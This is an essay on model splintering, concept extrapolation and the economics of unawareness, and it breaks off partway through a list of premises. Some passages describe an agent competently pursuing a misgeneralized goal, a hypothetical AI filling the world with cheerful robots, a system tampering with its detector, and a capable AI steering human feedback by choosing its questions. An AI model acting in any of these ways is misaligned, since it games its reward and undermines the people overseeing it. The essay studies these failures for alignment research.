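# Model splintering, concept extrapolation and the economic theory of growing awareness

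## Values written in the terms of an incomplete model

Model splintering occurs when an agent has a goal expressed in the terms of one model of the world and then moves to a better model, in which those terms no longer have a clear meaning. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, named the problem. Economists, logicians and philosophers study a related problem called unawareness, in which an agent reasons and chooses without having conceived of some possibilities, and sometimes discovers one of them.

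Suppose engineers train an AI system on a large set of labelled recordings to tell happy humans from sad ones, and it learns to sort new recordings well. They then set it to work on increasing the number of happy humans. Later, the system encounters humanoid robots that smile, laugh and say they are content. Its training does not settle whether these robots count as happy humans. Everyone in the recordings was human, so the labels gave the system no reason to distinguish humans from machines shaped like them. If it replaced the sad humans with cheerful robots, it would do well by every standard its training supplied.

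### What a goal can refer to

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict some facts from others. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong described it as a set of features, with probabilities for their possible values. A feature is a property the model can represent, such as the pressure of a gas or whether a face is smiling.

A reward function gives a number to each situation as the model describes it, and a learning system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the theory of choice, a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Both functions take their inputs from the model, so a value can refer only to what the model represents. If the model's features do not distinguish a human from a humanoid robot, any reward or utility function defined on those features must give the two the same number.

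Adding the missing feature lets the system express a distinction but gives it no evidence about whether the distinction matters. Suppose the system can represent the difference between humans and machines, but all its training examples were of humans. A reward function that counts happy humans then fits the labels perfectly, and so does one that counts smiling bodies of any material.

Ordinary words such as "happiness" can cause this problem. The essay *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together: a feeling of well-being, a smile, certain chemicals in the brain, a "yes" on a survey. The bundle also includes features that nobody has needed to mention, such as being a biological creature with a continuous identity. These features don't always occur together. A person with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling,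 and a trivial program can print "I am happy" forever. As long as the word is only used to describe, speakers can stretch it to cover such cases or coin a new one, whichever is more convenient. They have less freedom when the word defines an AI system's reward. For example, if a system that maximises happiness doesn't class the happiness of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, as true happiness, it may freely sacrifice their happiness to its other goals.

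### Changes in the model and changes in the world

An agent undergoes an ontological crisis when it discovers that the model in which its goals are written is wrong or incomplete. Armstrong's examples on AXRP are energy and inertial mass, whose Newtonian meanings physicists had to carry over into relativity. He sees such upheavals as one end of a continuum, with changes like repainting a car, which plainly leaves it a car, at the other.

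A model can become outdated when the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the stopping of the heart. The definition was easy to apply, and permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

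Machine learning researchers call it distribution shift when the data a system meets in use differ statistically from the data it learned on. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn only to tell white from green and then fail on animals in new habitats, though its features stay the same throughout. An ontological crisis changes the concepts themselves, and can happen to a physicist whose surroundings have not changed.

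Armstrong does not make much of this difference. In one of his toy examples, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on the picture and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI system later becomes able to change the text, so the captions no longer reliably match the expressions. He is willing to describe this as the system gaining either an ability or knowledge. That may be precise enough for designing a remedy, but it is too loose for a comparison with the economists, because they study changes in what an agent can represent, and data can shift without any such change.

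Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it with an agent that earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in that order. When the researchers replaced it with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles but accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They do not count this second failure as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was no longer competently pursuing any goal.

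The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, so specifying it better would not have helped. The definition does not require the agent to have a goal in any psychological sense, only that its behaviour in the new setting amounts to doing some other task well. A system that filled the world with cheerful robots would fit the definition if it was also capable of making humans happy.

### The decision theorist's table

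Decision theorists describe choices under uncertainty in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* introduces these terms with the example of a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her possible acts are to release a moth that may eat the plant or to keep uprooting it by hand. The states are the ways the world might be that affect the result but are outside her control. An act and a state together determine an outcome.

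| Act | State: the moth eats the pear if released | State: the moth fails to eat the pear if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Pear eradicated | Pear thriving, resources wasted |
| Keep uprooting by hand | Pear thriving | Pear thriving |

An event is a set of states. In this table, the event "the moth eats the pear" contains one state, but it would contain several if the conservationist also distinguished wet years from dry ones.

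In the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone considering a year on a boat. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, the year has an expected utility of 110, so she should go.

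The answer depends on how well the table describes the problem. Thoma calls her own table hopelessly underspecified, because she would also care whether she had enough money for the year, and the outcome "life on a boat, no storm damage" doesn't specify whether she does. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, wanted states and outcomes to include everything that might matter to the agent. He called a problem described that fully a grand world. Real people solve coarser versions, called small worlds, and Thoma reports the view that this is rational when they have good reason to expect that the grand world would give the same answer.

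That defence assumes that the agent has some idea of what the simplification leaves out. The conservationist does not. The moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants, and this has never occurred to her, so the table has no column for it. (In Australia in the 1920s the released moth did clear the cactus. Some other imported pest controls there ended badly.)

### Unsure, sure it is false, or unaware

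Suppose a conservationist is unsure whether the moth, once released, will eat native plants, and gives the claim a probability of, say, one in five. A colleague is sure the claim is false and gives it a probability of zero. Their predecessor has no concept of an introduced moth becoming a pest, so she is unaware of the possibility and gives the claim no probability at all, not even zero. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes uncertainty from unawareness by whether the agent can conceive of the event. An uncertain agent can conceive of it without knowing whether it obtains, while an unaware agent does not have it in mind at all. *Partial Awareness* (2018) describes unawareness more informally, as the matter being "not on my radar screen".

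Neither the colleague nor the predecessor prepares for a plague of moths, so they can look alike from outside. But the colleague is certain that the moth will leave native plants alone and would act on that certainty, while the predecessor has no view on whether it will. Holliday accordingly adopts the axiom that an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of the event's negation.

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) uses choices to test for the same asymmetry. Decision theorists call an event null for someone if changing what she would receive in that event never alters her preferences. Neither the colleague nor the predecessor would pay anything for a prize awarded only if the moth eats native plants. If the prize is instead awarded only if the moth leaves those plants alone, the colleague values it as much as a guaranteed prize, while the predecessor remains indifferent.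 Being sure that a claim is false therefore makes one event null, while being unaware of the claim makes both the event and its negation null.

Schipper concedes that the test is awkward to run on people. Someone who reads the fine print of a contract may discover risks she had never thought of, and she cannot become unaware of them again for the next trial. He finds it more natural to read such choices as one party's beliefs about how another would choose. The test is easier to run on an AI system, because an engineer can restore a saved copy of the system after each trial.

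An influential early definition in economics blurred the line between error and unawareness. Modica and Rustichini proposed in 1994 that a person is unaware of something when she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Holliday's counterexample is an overconfident investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and fraudulently hiding its losses. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he thinks he has it. The 1994 definition therefore makes him unaware of the firm's profitability, which is absurd, because he has been thinking about it. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to the colleague if the moth turns out to be a pest. Error and unawareness can still be linked. The investor may be so confident because he has never conceived of a fraud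 this sophisticated.

Steele and Stefánsson use a broader and more practical notion of unawareness. They count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor the possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Unawareness then covers absent-minded people as well as those who lacked the concept altogether, such as the early industrialists who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect. This definition suits machines because applying it requires judging what can influence a decision, not what a machine has "in mind".

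### Two literatures and two questions

The formal study of unawareness began in logic. Standard logics of knowledge oddly imply that an agent knows every tautology and everything that follows from what it knows. In 1988 the computer scientists Fagin and Halpern used a formal notion of awareness to separate what an agent explicitly knows from what is merely implicit in its knowledge. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* describes the economics papers that followed from the 1990s on. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, place these papers in a dispute among economists, dating from the 1920s, over whether people can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. Both sides mostly assumed that people had the complete list of states, and the work on unawareness dropped this assumption. A later branch deals with how beliefs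 should change when the list grows. Its best-known rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old events unchanged.

The alignment literature is younger and much less settled. Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, began describing model splintering in 2020 in posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. By 2022 he was at the company Aligned AI, working on a remedy he calls concept extrapolation and testing it on image classifiers. He told AXRP that how easily human values can be extended to new environments was far more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

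The two groups may not be studying the same problem. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given and study how growing awareness changes its beliefs, whereas Armstrong is worried about the ends themselves. Economists also tend to assume that an agent reasons perfectly about everything within its awareness, which nobody would assume of an image classifier. Yet the predecessor who never thought of the moth as a pest and the AI system that never had to separate humans from robots seem to face a similar problem. If the likeness is close, alignment researchers could use more than thirty years of exact results.

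How closely do the two literatures describe the same thing? What did researchers find when they tried to build systems that could separate features that were correlated in the training data?

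## How model splintering is defined

Armstrong formally defined model splintering in August 2020, in the first of five posts he grouped as *Generalised models*. The post studies the step from one imperfect model to another. He thinks most theoretical work compares an agent's model with an ideal one, and so overlooks the moment when a goal loses its meaning. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives a probability to every computable hypothesis about its observations. If the evidence led AIXI to switch from classical physics to quantum mechanics, some hypotheses would become less probable and others more so, as happens after every observation, so nothing in the algorithm would mark the change as unusual.

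### Features, environments and predictions

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, each with a name and a range of possible values. A feature may have several values at once or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. A world is any assignment of values to the features, however absurd. E, the set of environments, contains only the worlds in which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian mechanics, E would exclude worlds with extreme speeds or extreme gravitational fields.

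Q contains the model's predictions as conditional probabilities. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment belongs to the set E₁, given that it belongs to E₂. Armstrong does not require Q to be defined for every pair of sets. For example, the ideal gas law can be used to calculate a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount. It counts as a model even though it can't be used to calculate the pressure from the volume alone.

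Features get their meaning from their connections in Q, not from their names. In F, temperature and the frequency of a light are both just positive numbers, and temperature is distinguished by its connection in Q with pressure and volume. A feature can therefore lose some of its meaning when its connections to other features weaken. Armstrong's historical example is gender in middle-class Victorian England. Anyone who knew that a person wore dresses in public could predict that she had no vote and, if she was married, that she owned no property, whereas the same observation now predicts much less.

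### From the ideal gas law to van der Waals

A model M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗} is a refinement of M if it covers every environment of M and is at least as good by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong defines "covers" using a map q from a subset E∗₀ of E∗ onto E. The map sends each environment in E∗₀ to one environment in E, and every environment in E has one or more counterparts in E∗₀. Environments in E∗ but outside E∗₀ have no counterpart in E.

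The map also makes the predictions comparable. To find what M∗ predicts about old environments, take all the new environments that correspond to them:

Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q sends into E₁. M∗ is a refinement if Q∗₀ is at least as good as Q.

Take the ideal gas law, PV = ncT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and c a constant. These four quantities are the features, and E contains gases under standard conditions, where all gases behave in roughly the same way. The van der Waals equation is more accurate:

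(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = ncT

Here b is the volume that the molecules in one mole of the gas take up, and it differs from gas to gas. Armstrong's new model adds b as a fifth feature. (He leaves out a, for the attraction between molecules, which would need a sixth.) A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure were one environment in the old model and are two in the new one. The map q drops b, so it sends both to the same environment in the old model. Q∗₀ is then the new equation averaged over the gases in the world. It is at least as accurate as the ideal gas law, so the new model is a refinement.

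Armstrong also counts some changes that add no features as refinements. Q can improve on the same environments, or the set of environments can grow, as when a system moves from its training environment to a more varied test environment.

### Counting the red objects

Suppose an agent has a reward function R on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the new model that satisfies

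R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

for every environment e∗ in E∗₀. So wherever the old model applied, the new reward has to equal the old one. Elsewhere it can take any value.

Refactorings can therefore disagree only outside E∗₀. Any refactoring of a reward on the ideal gas model must give the litre of nitrogen and the litre of oxygen the same value, because q maps both to the same old environment. So in this formalism, merely dividing old environments more finely never makes a reward ambiguous.

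Armstrong's main example uses two kinds of object invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. The first model has two features, colour and texture, and its environments contain only rubes and bleggs. The reward is the number of red objects.

If we add two features, shape and whether the object glows, the agent can reward red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things. It can also use any weighted sum of the four counts if the weights add up to one, because a rube has all four properties and a blegg has none. The weights can be negative. Armstrong's example is a reward that counts cubes, adds half a point each for smoothness and darkness, and subtracts a point for redness. It gets colour backwards but still gives every rube one point and every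 blegg zero.

All these rewards are refactorings of "count the red objects". The new model can describe a blue cube but assigns it zero probability, so the rewards agree on everything that can happen and nothing has splintered. Armstrong then divides colour more finely, so that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple. The reward doesn't splinter here either, as long as every reddish thing is still a smooth dark cube.

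One new object is enough to change the result. Suppose the world contains a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one red cube that is furred and does not glow.

| Reward for each object | Rube | Blegg | Red furred cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count smooth objects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of red, smooth, cube and dark | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

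The old reward counted red objects, but redness and smoothness always went together in the old environments, so the reward's values there fit a count of either property. Those values therefore don't determine whether the cube should count. The rarity of the new object affects how often this ambiguity matters, but not whether the reward splinters.

### Why a refactoring has to be natural

Suppose the new object is another perfect rube instead of a furred one. The agent could still adopt the reward "count all red objects except that one". This is a refactoring of the old reward because the two match in every old environment, but it gives a different result from the plain count when the new object is included. The same problem arises if the old environment runs for a few more seconds. If any difference between refactorings counted as splintering, every change in the world would splinter every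 reward.

This is an old problem in philosophy. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations alone can't justify expecting green emeralds rather than blue ones after that date.

Armstrong therefore admits only natural refactorings. A natural refactoring approximately equals the old reward on E∗₀ and has a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the new features, which must themselves be simple. The refinement splinters R if R has two natural refactorings that are not approximately equal. Counting red objects and counting smooth ones are both natural, but only the first counts the red furred cube, so the cube splinters the reward. A count with an exception for one particular rube is not natural, so an extra rube does not splinter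 the reward.

He extends the definition from rewards to features by defining, for any feature, a reward that is one when the feature's value falls in some chosen range and zero otherwise. If a refinement splinters such a reward, it splinters the feature, and a refinement that splinters at least one feature splinters the model. His example is total rest mass, which splinters in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity.

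In a companion post, Armstrong defines splintering slightly differently, saying that a reward splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring. This definition also covers a reward with no natural refactoring in the new model, which the fuller definition leaves out because it requires two that disagree. The companion definition seems better on this point, since having no natural refactoring is at least as serious a problem as having two that disagree.

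### Start from the training model

An agent may refine its model many times, and the order of the refinements can hide a splintering. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg, while in the wider world colour and shape vary independently. The reward in training is again the number of red objects. Four models are possible, depending on which features the agent has and which environments it considers.

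| | Training environments | Wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Count red | Count red |
| Colour and shape | Count red or count cubes (always equal) | Count red or count cubes (often different) |

An agent that starts at the top left and moves right can distinguish objects only by colour, so it continues to count red objects. When it then gains the concept of shape and moves down, its reward is already defined over the wider world, including red eggs, and the only natural way to extend it is to keep counting red objects. Neither step shows any ambiguity. If the agent instead goes directly from the top left to the bottom right, it finds two natural rewards that disagree.

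Armstrong concludes that natural refactoring is not transitive, meaning that two natural refactorings in a row need not amount to a natural one. By his own definition, though, "count red" is still a natural refactoring when the step is made directly, but it is no longer the only one. His practical advice holds either way. An agent whose reward comes from training should check for splintering by comparing its current model directly with the training model. If it compares only with its latest refactoring, it may keep a decision about colour that the training data never supported.

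This advice also applies to features that nobody noticed during training. Suppose an AI system that sorts rubes from bleggs later learns about the metals inside them. All the training rubes contained palladium, but many rubes outside training contain vanadium. If the system redescribes its training environments to include the metals and compares them with the new ones, it can see that the reward could have been about palladium all along. It can then discover that it has left its training distribution in a feature that neither it nor its supervisors were tracking.

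### Rewards that keep the background fixed

The system that replaced sad humans with cheerful robots failed because of a feature that never varied in training. Armstrong suggests a feature-preserving reward, which favours environments that resemble the training environments in all their features, including features the labels don't cover.

He measures resemblance by log Q(e), the logarithm of the probability that the training model gives to environment e. This is near zero for very probable environments and strongly negative for strange ones. He then combines it with the training reward R:

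(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e)

Here max R is the highest value of R in training. He offers this formula as one option among many, but as written it doesn't penalize strangeness when the training reward is at its maximum, as it would be in a world of robots that look perfectly happy. Suppose training rewards run from 0 to 10. An ordinary environment with a reward of 8 and a probability of one in a hundred scores 2 × (−4.6), or about −9. A bizarre one with a reward of 10 and a probability of one in a million scores 0 × (−13.8), which is zero, the best possible score. A plain sum, R(e) + log Q(e), ranks the ordinary environment higher, at 3.4 compared with −3.8 for the bizarre one.

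Armstrong himself worries that such rewards are too restrictive. If time is a feature, every moment after training is unprecedented. If all the humans in the training set share some trait, humans without it lower the score. He suggests adding examples that vary the feature, such as robots labelled as not being happy humans. Designers can also state explicitly that certain features may go beyond their training range, or that certain correlated features may separate. For instance, a medical AI trained on healthy people might be allowed to treat working digestion and brain activity as separate and to concentrate on brain activity. Each permission gives the system another way to go wrong. Designers also have to know which features to list, which is hard when the problem comes from a feature nobody thought about.

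### The later mathematics

In *Generalised models as a category* (2021), Armstrong recast the formalism in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects together with the transformations, or morphisms, between them. The objects are models. A morphism is a relation r that links environments of one model with environments of another, and any environment may have several links. If A is a set of environments in the first model and B a set in the second, the relation has to satisfy

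Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)),

where r(A) is everything linked to A and r⁻¹(B) everything linked to B. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links: whatever leaves A must arrive somewhere in r(A).

The new framework covers coarser models as well as finer ones, and it divides refinement into two steps. The agent first moves to richer environments without changing its predictions about the old ones, and then replaces its probabilities with better ones. In his slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong describes most model changes as refinements followed by improvements of this kind.

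Ordinary learning fits the framework badly. Armstrong lists Bayesian updating as an example of a morphism, but it satisfies only the second inequality. In a Bayesian update, an agent discards the environments that its evidence has ruled out. For example, an agent might give a probability of 0.6 to a room being empty and then see someone inside. The discarded environments had a weight of 0.6 and now have no links, so the first inequality would require 0.6 to be no greater than zero.

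In June 2021 Armstrong proved that any two models connected by a morphism have an underlying model that contains the features of both and reproduces the probabilities of each, so the two are different views of one reality. The theorem does not apply to the ideal gas law and a model of bouncing atoms, because the gas law is only an approximation and the two models' probabilities conflict. A later theorem covers such cases by allowing a mismatch between the underlying model and the two original ones. Armstrong proposes the smallest possible mismatch as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. This mismatch is small if the models make similar predictions, or if they disagree only about improbable situations. The measure does not account for how differently the two models describe the world, so an agent could replace all its concepts and the measured crisis could still be close to zero.

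A category theorist reviewed the project in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022) and concluded that nobody had yet found the right morphisms. The models express connections between features as probabilities, but the relation between two models can only class a pair of environments as compatible or incompatible. The reviewer suggests making the morphism a probability distribution over pairs of environments. Category theory has little to work on until the right morphisms are found. Mathematicians could then prove that a given method of updating models is safe, or that no method can be safe under certain conditions.

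In his slides, Armstrong lists changes of environment as well integrated into the category, but not features or improvements to Q. The gap in features matters for splintering because the definition of a natural refactoring depends on which features are simple. The later work clarified what it means for one model to refine another, but left the word "simply" as vague as before.

He also changed the role of the reward in *Reward splintering for AI design*, where the AI system creates and updates its own features, and the reward is the only feature that humans assign. This is closer to how engineers train neural networks, whose internal features nobody chooses.

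### How simple is "simple"?

Armstrong concedes that the definition uses loose terms. Two rewards can be more or less equal, and a definition can be more or less simple, so he suggests speaking of degrees of naturalness and splintering. He also notes that simplicity depends heavily on the choice of features, such as whether a model contains "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperature".

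The looseness affects even his gas example. Suppose an agent is rewarded for keeping the pressure of a gas low. Under the ideal gas law, pressure equals ncT/V, so an agent that keeps ncT/V low earns the same reward. In dense gases the law fails and the two quantities differ, but both have short definitions in the features of the van der Waals model. Moving to that model splinters the reward if ncT/V is simple enough to count as natural, and the definition does not settle whether it is.

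An unnatural refactoring can also be the right one. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, so its reward needs an exception for particular objects, which the naturalness requirement rules out. The exception becomes simple if the robot has "is in the display case" among its features. The requirement therefore works only for a system that already tracks the relevant features. A system that lacks them may confidently extend its reward in the wrong way.

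### Leaving the training distribution without a new model

Armstrong presented splintering as a way to restate the problem of distribution shift. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the goal misgeneralization paper, read it the same way when he summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Researchers usually say only that a system is out of distribution. Shah saw splintering as a more formal approach, which compares the system's old model with its new one. He described it as the division of coarse environments into finer ones, as when "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. That description fits many refinements, but by Armstrong's definition such a division never makes a reward ambiguous by itself. The red furred cube does make the reward ambiguous, and it is not a finer version of anything in the old model.

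Another commenter thought the link with distribution shift was weak. Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell cats from dogs in small colour pictures, and all the training cats are black and all the dogs white. The classifier learns to go by colour. When someone shows it a white cat, the classifier is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities have not changed. The commenter concluded that going out of distribution happens to a system, while model refinement is a change the system makes to itself.

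The formalism can represent this case, since a larger set of environments with the same features counts as a refinement. The rules "call black animals cats" and "call cats cats" give the same labels to the training pictures but different labels to the white cat. Whether this counts as splintering under the definition depends on the features. If they are the colours of individual pixels, "black" is simple to define and "cat" is extremely complicated, so the colour rule may be the only natural one and the reward would seem to carry over without trouble. The definition identifies the splintering only if the model contains something like shape. The classifier itself has not changed, so the refinement is in an observer's description of it.

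Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might apply to the other. The commenter answered that the two problems are prevented differently. Engineers can guard against distribution shift by controlling the environment or having the system detect when its surroundings drift, but they have to change how the system learns to guard against bad refinements. Once either problem has arisen, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong said he was most interested in what a system could do for itself at that point, without anyone switching it off. He kept to this view on AXRP in 2022, saying that his formalism could capture even the smallest changes of setting.

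The commenter proposed defining rewards only on features that no refinement will alter, namely the system's sensor readings and motor commands. Such a reward would not splinter, but it might be the wrong one. In training, "the object is red" and "my detector reports red" always go together, so the intended reward could be based on either. Defining the reward on the detector selects the second, which gives a system that can tamper with its detector a reason to do so. Armstrong would rather have the system model both and treat any divergence between them as a splintering of its reward.

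The same commenter raised a difficulty that applies beyond the cat example. In most machine learning systems, the designers fix F at the start, and learning changes only the parameters that determine Q. More generally, anyone describing a system can make F large enough that every later change counts as a change in Q. Whether a neural network has gained a concept or only adjusted its probabilities therefore depends partly on how an observer describes it. This is not a problem for Armstrong, because he counts both as changes of model, but the economists' theory treats gaining a concept and revising a probability as different kinds of change.

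## Concept extrapolation as the proposed remedy

In 2022 Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman distinguished four terms they had been conflating. Model splintering happens when any feature or concept breaks down, and value splintering happens when a value, reward or goal becomes invalid as a result. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the old model to the new one, and value extrapolation means doing this for a value, reward or goal.

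| | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature or concept | Model splintering | Concept extrapolation |
| A value, reward or goal | Value splintering | Value extrapolation |

Franklin and colleagues add that the extension should be safe and preserve as much of the concept's meaning as possible. Safety is itself something people value, so the standard for a good extension includes a concept that also needs extending. Armstrong accepted this circularity on the AXRP podcast.

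A concept can splinter without splintering the reward that depends on it. In an example from *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI system earns a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction", and later finds that the people who clicked in its training data had almost always smiled. It can't tell whether clicks or smiles earned the reward, but the reward splinters only when clicks and smiles stop occurring together, for instance when a smiling person leaves without clicking.

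### Detecting the problem

Armstrong's procedure is for the system to detect that its reward has several natural extensions, list them, and then decide how to act. For detection he gives each candidate reward r a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is the distance between r and the training reward R on the labelled data, and c(r) is the complexity of r. Simple candidates that fit the labels get the most weight. He then writes m(r) for the highest expected score that any policy could achieve on r, and measures splintering by

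Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term is the weighted total the system would achieve if it could pursue each candidate separately. The second is the best it can do with a single policy for the weighted mixture.

Suppose there are two candidates, R0 and R1, each with a weight of one half, and three possible actions.

| Action | R0 | R1 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
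| B | 0 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best scores on the separate candidates are 20 and 18, which average 19. The best single action for the mixture is A, which scores 10, so the measure is 9. When the weights add up to one, as here, the measure equals the average gain from learning which candidate is right before acting. If a fourth action scored 20 on R0 and 18 on R1, the measure would fall to zero, although the two rewards would still differ on A and B. The measure therefore reflects only ambiguity that affects what the system should do.

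### Listing the candidates

Armstrong said on AXRP that getting the right extension onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing from it. Most machine learning methods produce only one candidate. He thinks most of the problem is already solved if a system trained on videos of happy people is choosing between making more such videos and making actual people happy.

Even simple cases have an enormous number of candidates. Armstrong's example is a set of pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features that could explain the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could explain them too. New pictures without labels can show which distinctions matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, the system should separate the top digit from the bottom one. If they combine the left half of one digit with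 the right half of another, it should separate the halves.

Sometimes an old concept has several legitimate successors. Temperature once meant how hot or cold things feel. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, while neuroscientists study the sensation. Armstrong regards both concepts as direct descendants of the old one.

### Asking a human

In the example with three actions, the system could learn from a single human answer whether to take A or B. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends asking the questions that best distinguish between candidate rewards that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had their agent present two pictures, one for each candidate reward, so that a person could pick the right one.

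Armstrong nonetheless calls this a stopgap for current systems. A capable system may be able to predict that one honest-looking question will lead people to endorse R0 and another to endorse R1. It can then choose its own reward, with human approval, by choosing which question to ask. Designers could train it on examples of manipulative and acceptable questions, but eventually it could also predict and steer people's judgements about which questions are acceptable. At that point, Armstrong concludes, people have nothing left to teach it, and it must extend its values by its own judgement, preferably with extra caution.

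### Two kinds of caution

A system that can't ask may still act cautiously. If it maximizes the average of R0 and R1, it picks A and gets nothing if R1 is right. If it maximizes the minimum, it picks C and is sure of 6. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent" uses the average.

The idea of using the minimum comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in the setting the designer had in mind. In a new setting, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, the agent considers the true rewards that could explain the written one and plans to avoid risk. Armstrong describes this as maximizing the minimum of all the possible rewards, and considers it extreme.

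The average is sensitive to candidates with very large values. If B scored 1,800 on R1 instead of 18, it would win easily, even though R1 was no more likely to be right. The minimum is not affected by that change, but it lets a low score on any one candidate rule out an option, however improbable that candidate is.

Armstrong suggested on AXRP that a system could add the logarithms of the scores. This also rules out A, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding logarithms ranks actions by the product of their scores, so if A scored 2 on R1, it would beat C by 40 to 36, even though C would still have the higher minimum score. Under this rule, a large gain on one candidate can make up for some loss on another. Armstrong thinks this suits human values, which tend to have diminishing returns. Few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers they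 might give lead to a world with both art and living people.

### When people have no answer

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail, where more feedback helps, from undefined preferences, where a system has to build a reasonable extension.

The system can consider why people valued the concept. People value happiness largely as an inner state, so if smiles no longer indicate inner happiness, the system should follow inner happiness. It can also use meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish for them to be consistent or simple. If these support several extensions of the concept, Armstrong would accept those extensions as valid and have the system adopt a cautious mixture of them.

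His favourite historical case is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The words and intentions of 1776 did not include women's suffrage, but he sees a fairly direct path from one to the other. The example shows that people can extend a value well. It is less useful as a guide to method, because the people judging it a success already accept the result.

### Values that suddenly reverse

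Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether concepts splinter all the time. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. A person's wish for a high bank balance could therefore extend in the usual way or reverse once the blockchain reached a certain length. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extensions is always growing, but said the number of useful and acceptable ones is not.

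Filan replied that caution fails if the list includes such reversals. Raising the bank balance by 10 would score 10 on one candidate and −10 on the other. The average is zero and the minimum is −10, so neither rule gives the system a reason to raise it. Armstrong conceded that cautious mixtures don't really work for directly opposed values, though they work better for values that merely compete. A goal of making paperclips can be combined with human flourishing, for example, because the world can contain more of both.

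Armstrong argued that odd extensions would mostly cancel out, because for every candidate on which human life suddenly becomes bad, there is another on which it becomes twice as good. If the ordinary value is 1, averaging it with −1 and 2 gives two thirds, so the system would still value life, though less than before. Filan asked why the two odd extensions should be treated as equally likely. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, and appealed to simplicity, to the absence of such reversals elsewhere in human values, and to what people would say if asked. These are sensible reasons to exclude reversals, but they require a judgement about which extensions are natural, the same judgement that Armstrong's definition of splintering left vague.

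### The case for necessity

Armstrong believes that an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world cannot be aligned without extrapolating human values. His argument has four premises:

1. Training data do not fully determine the concepts in a system's goals.
2. A capable system will encounter or create situations outside its training range.
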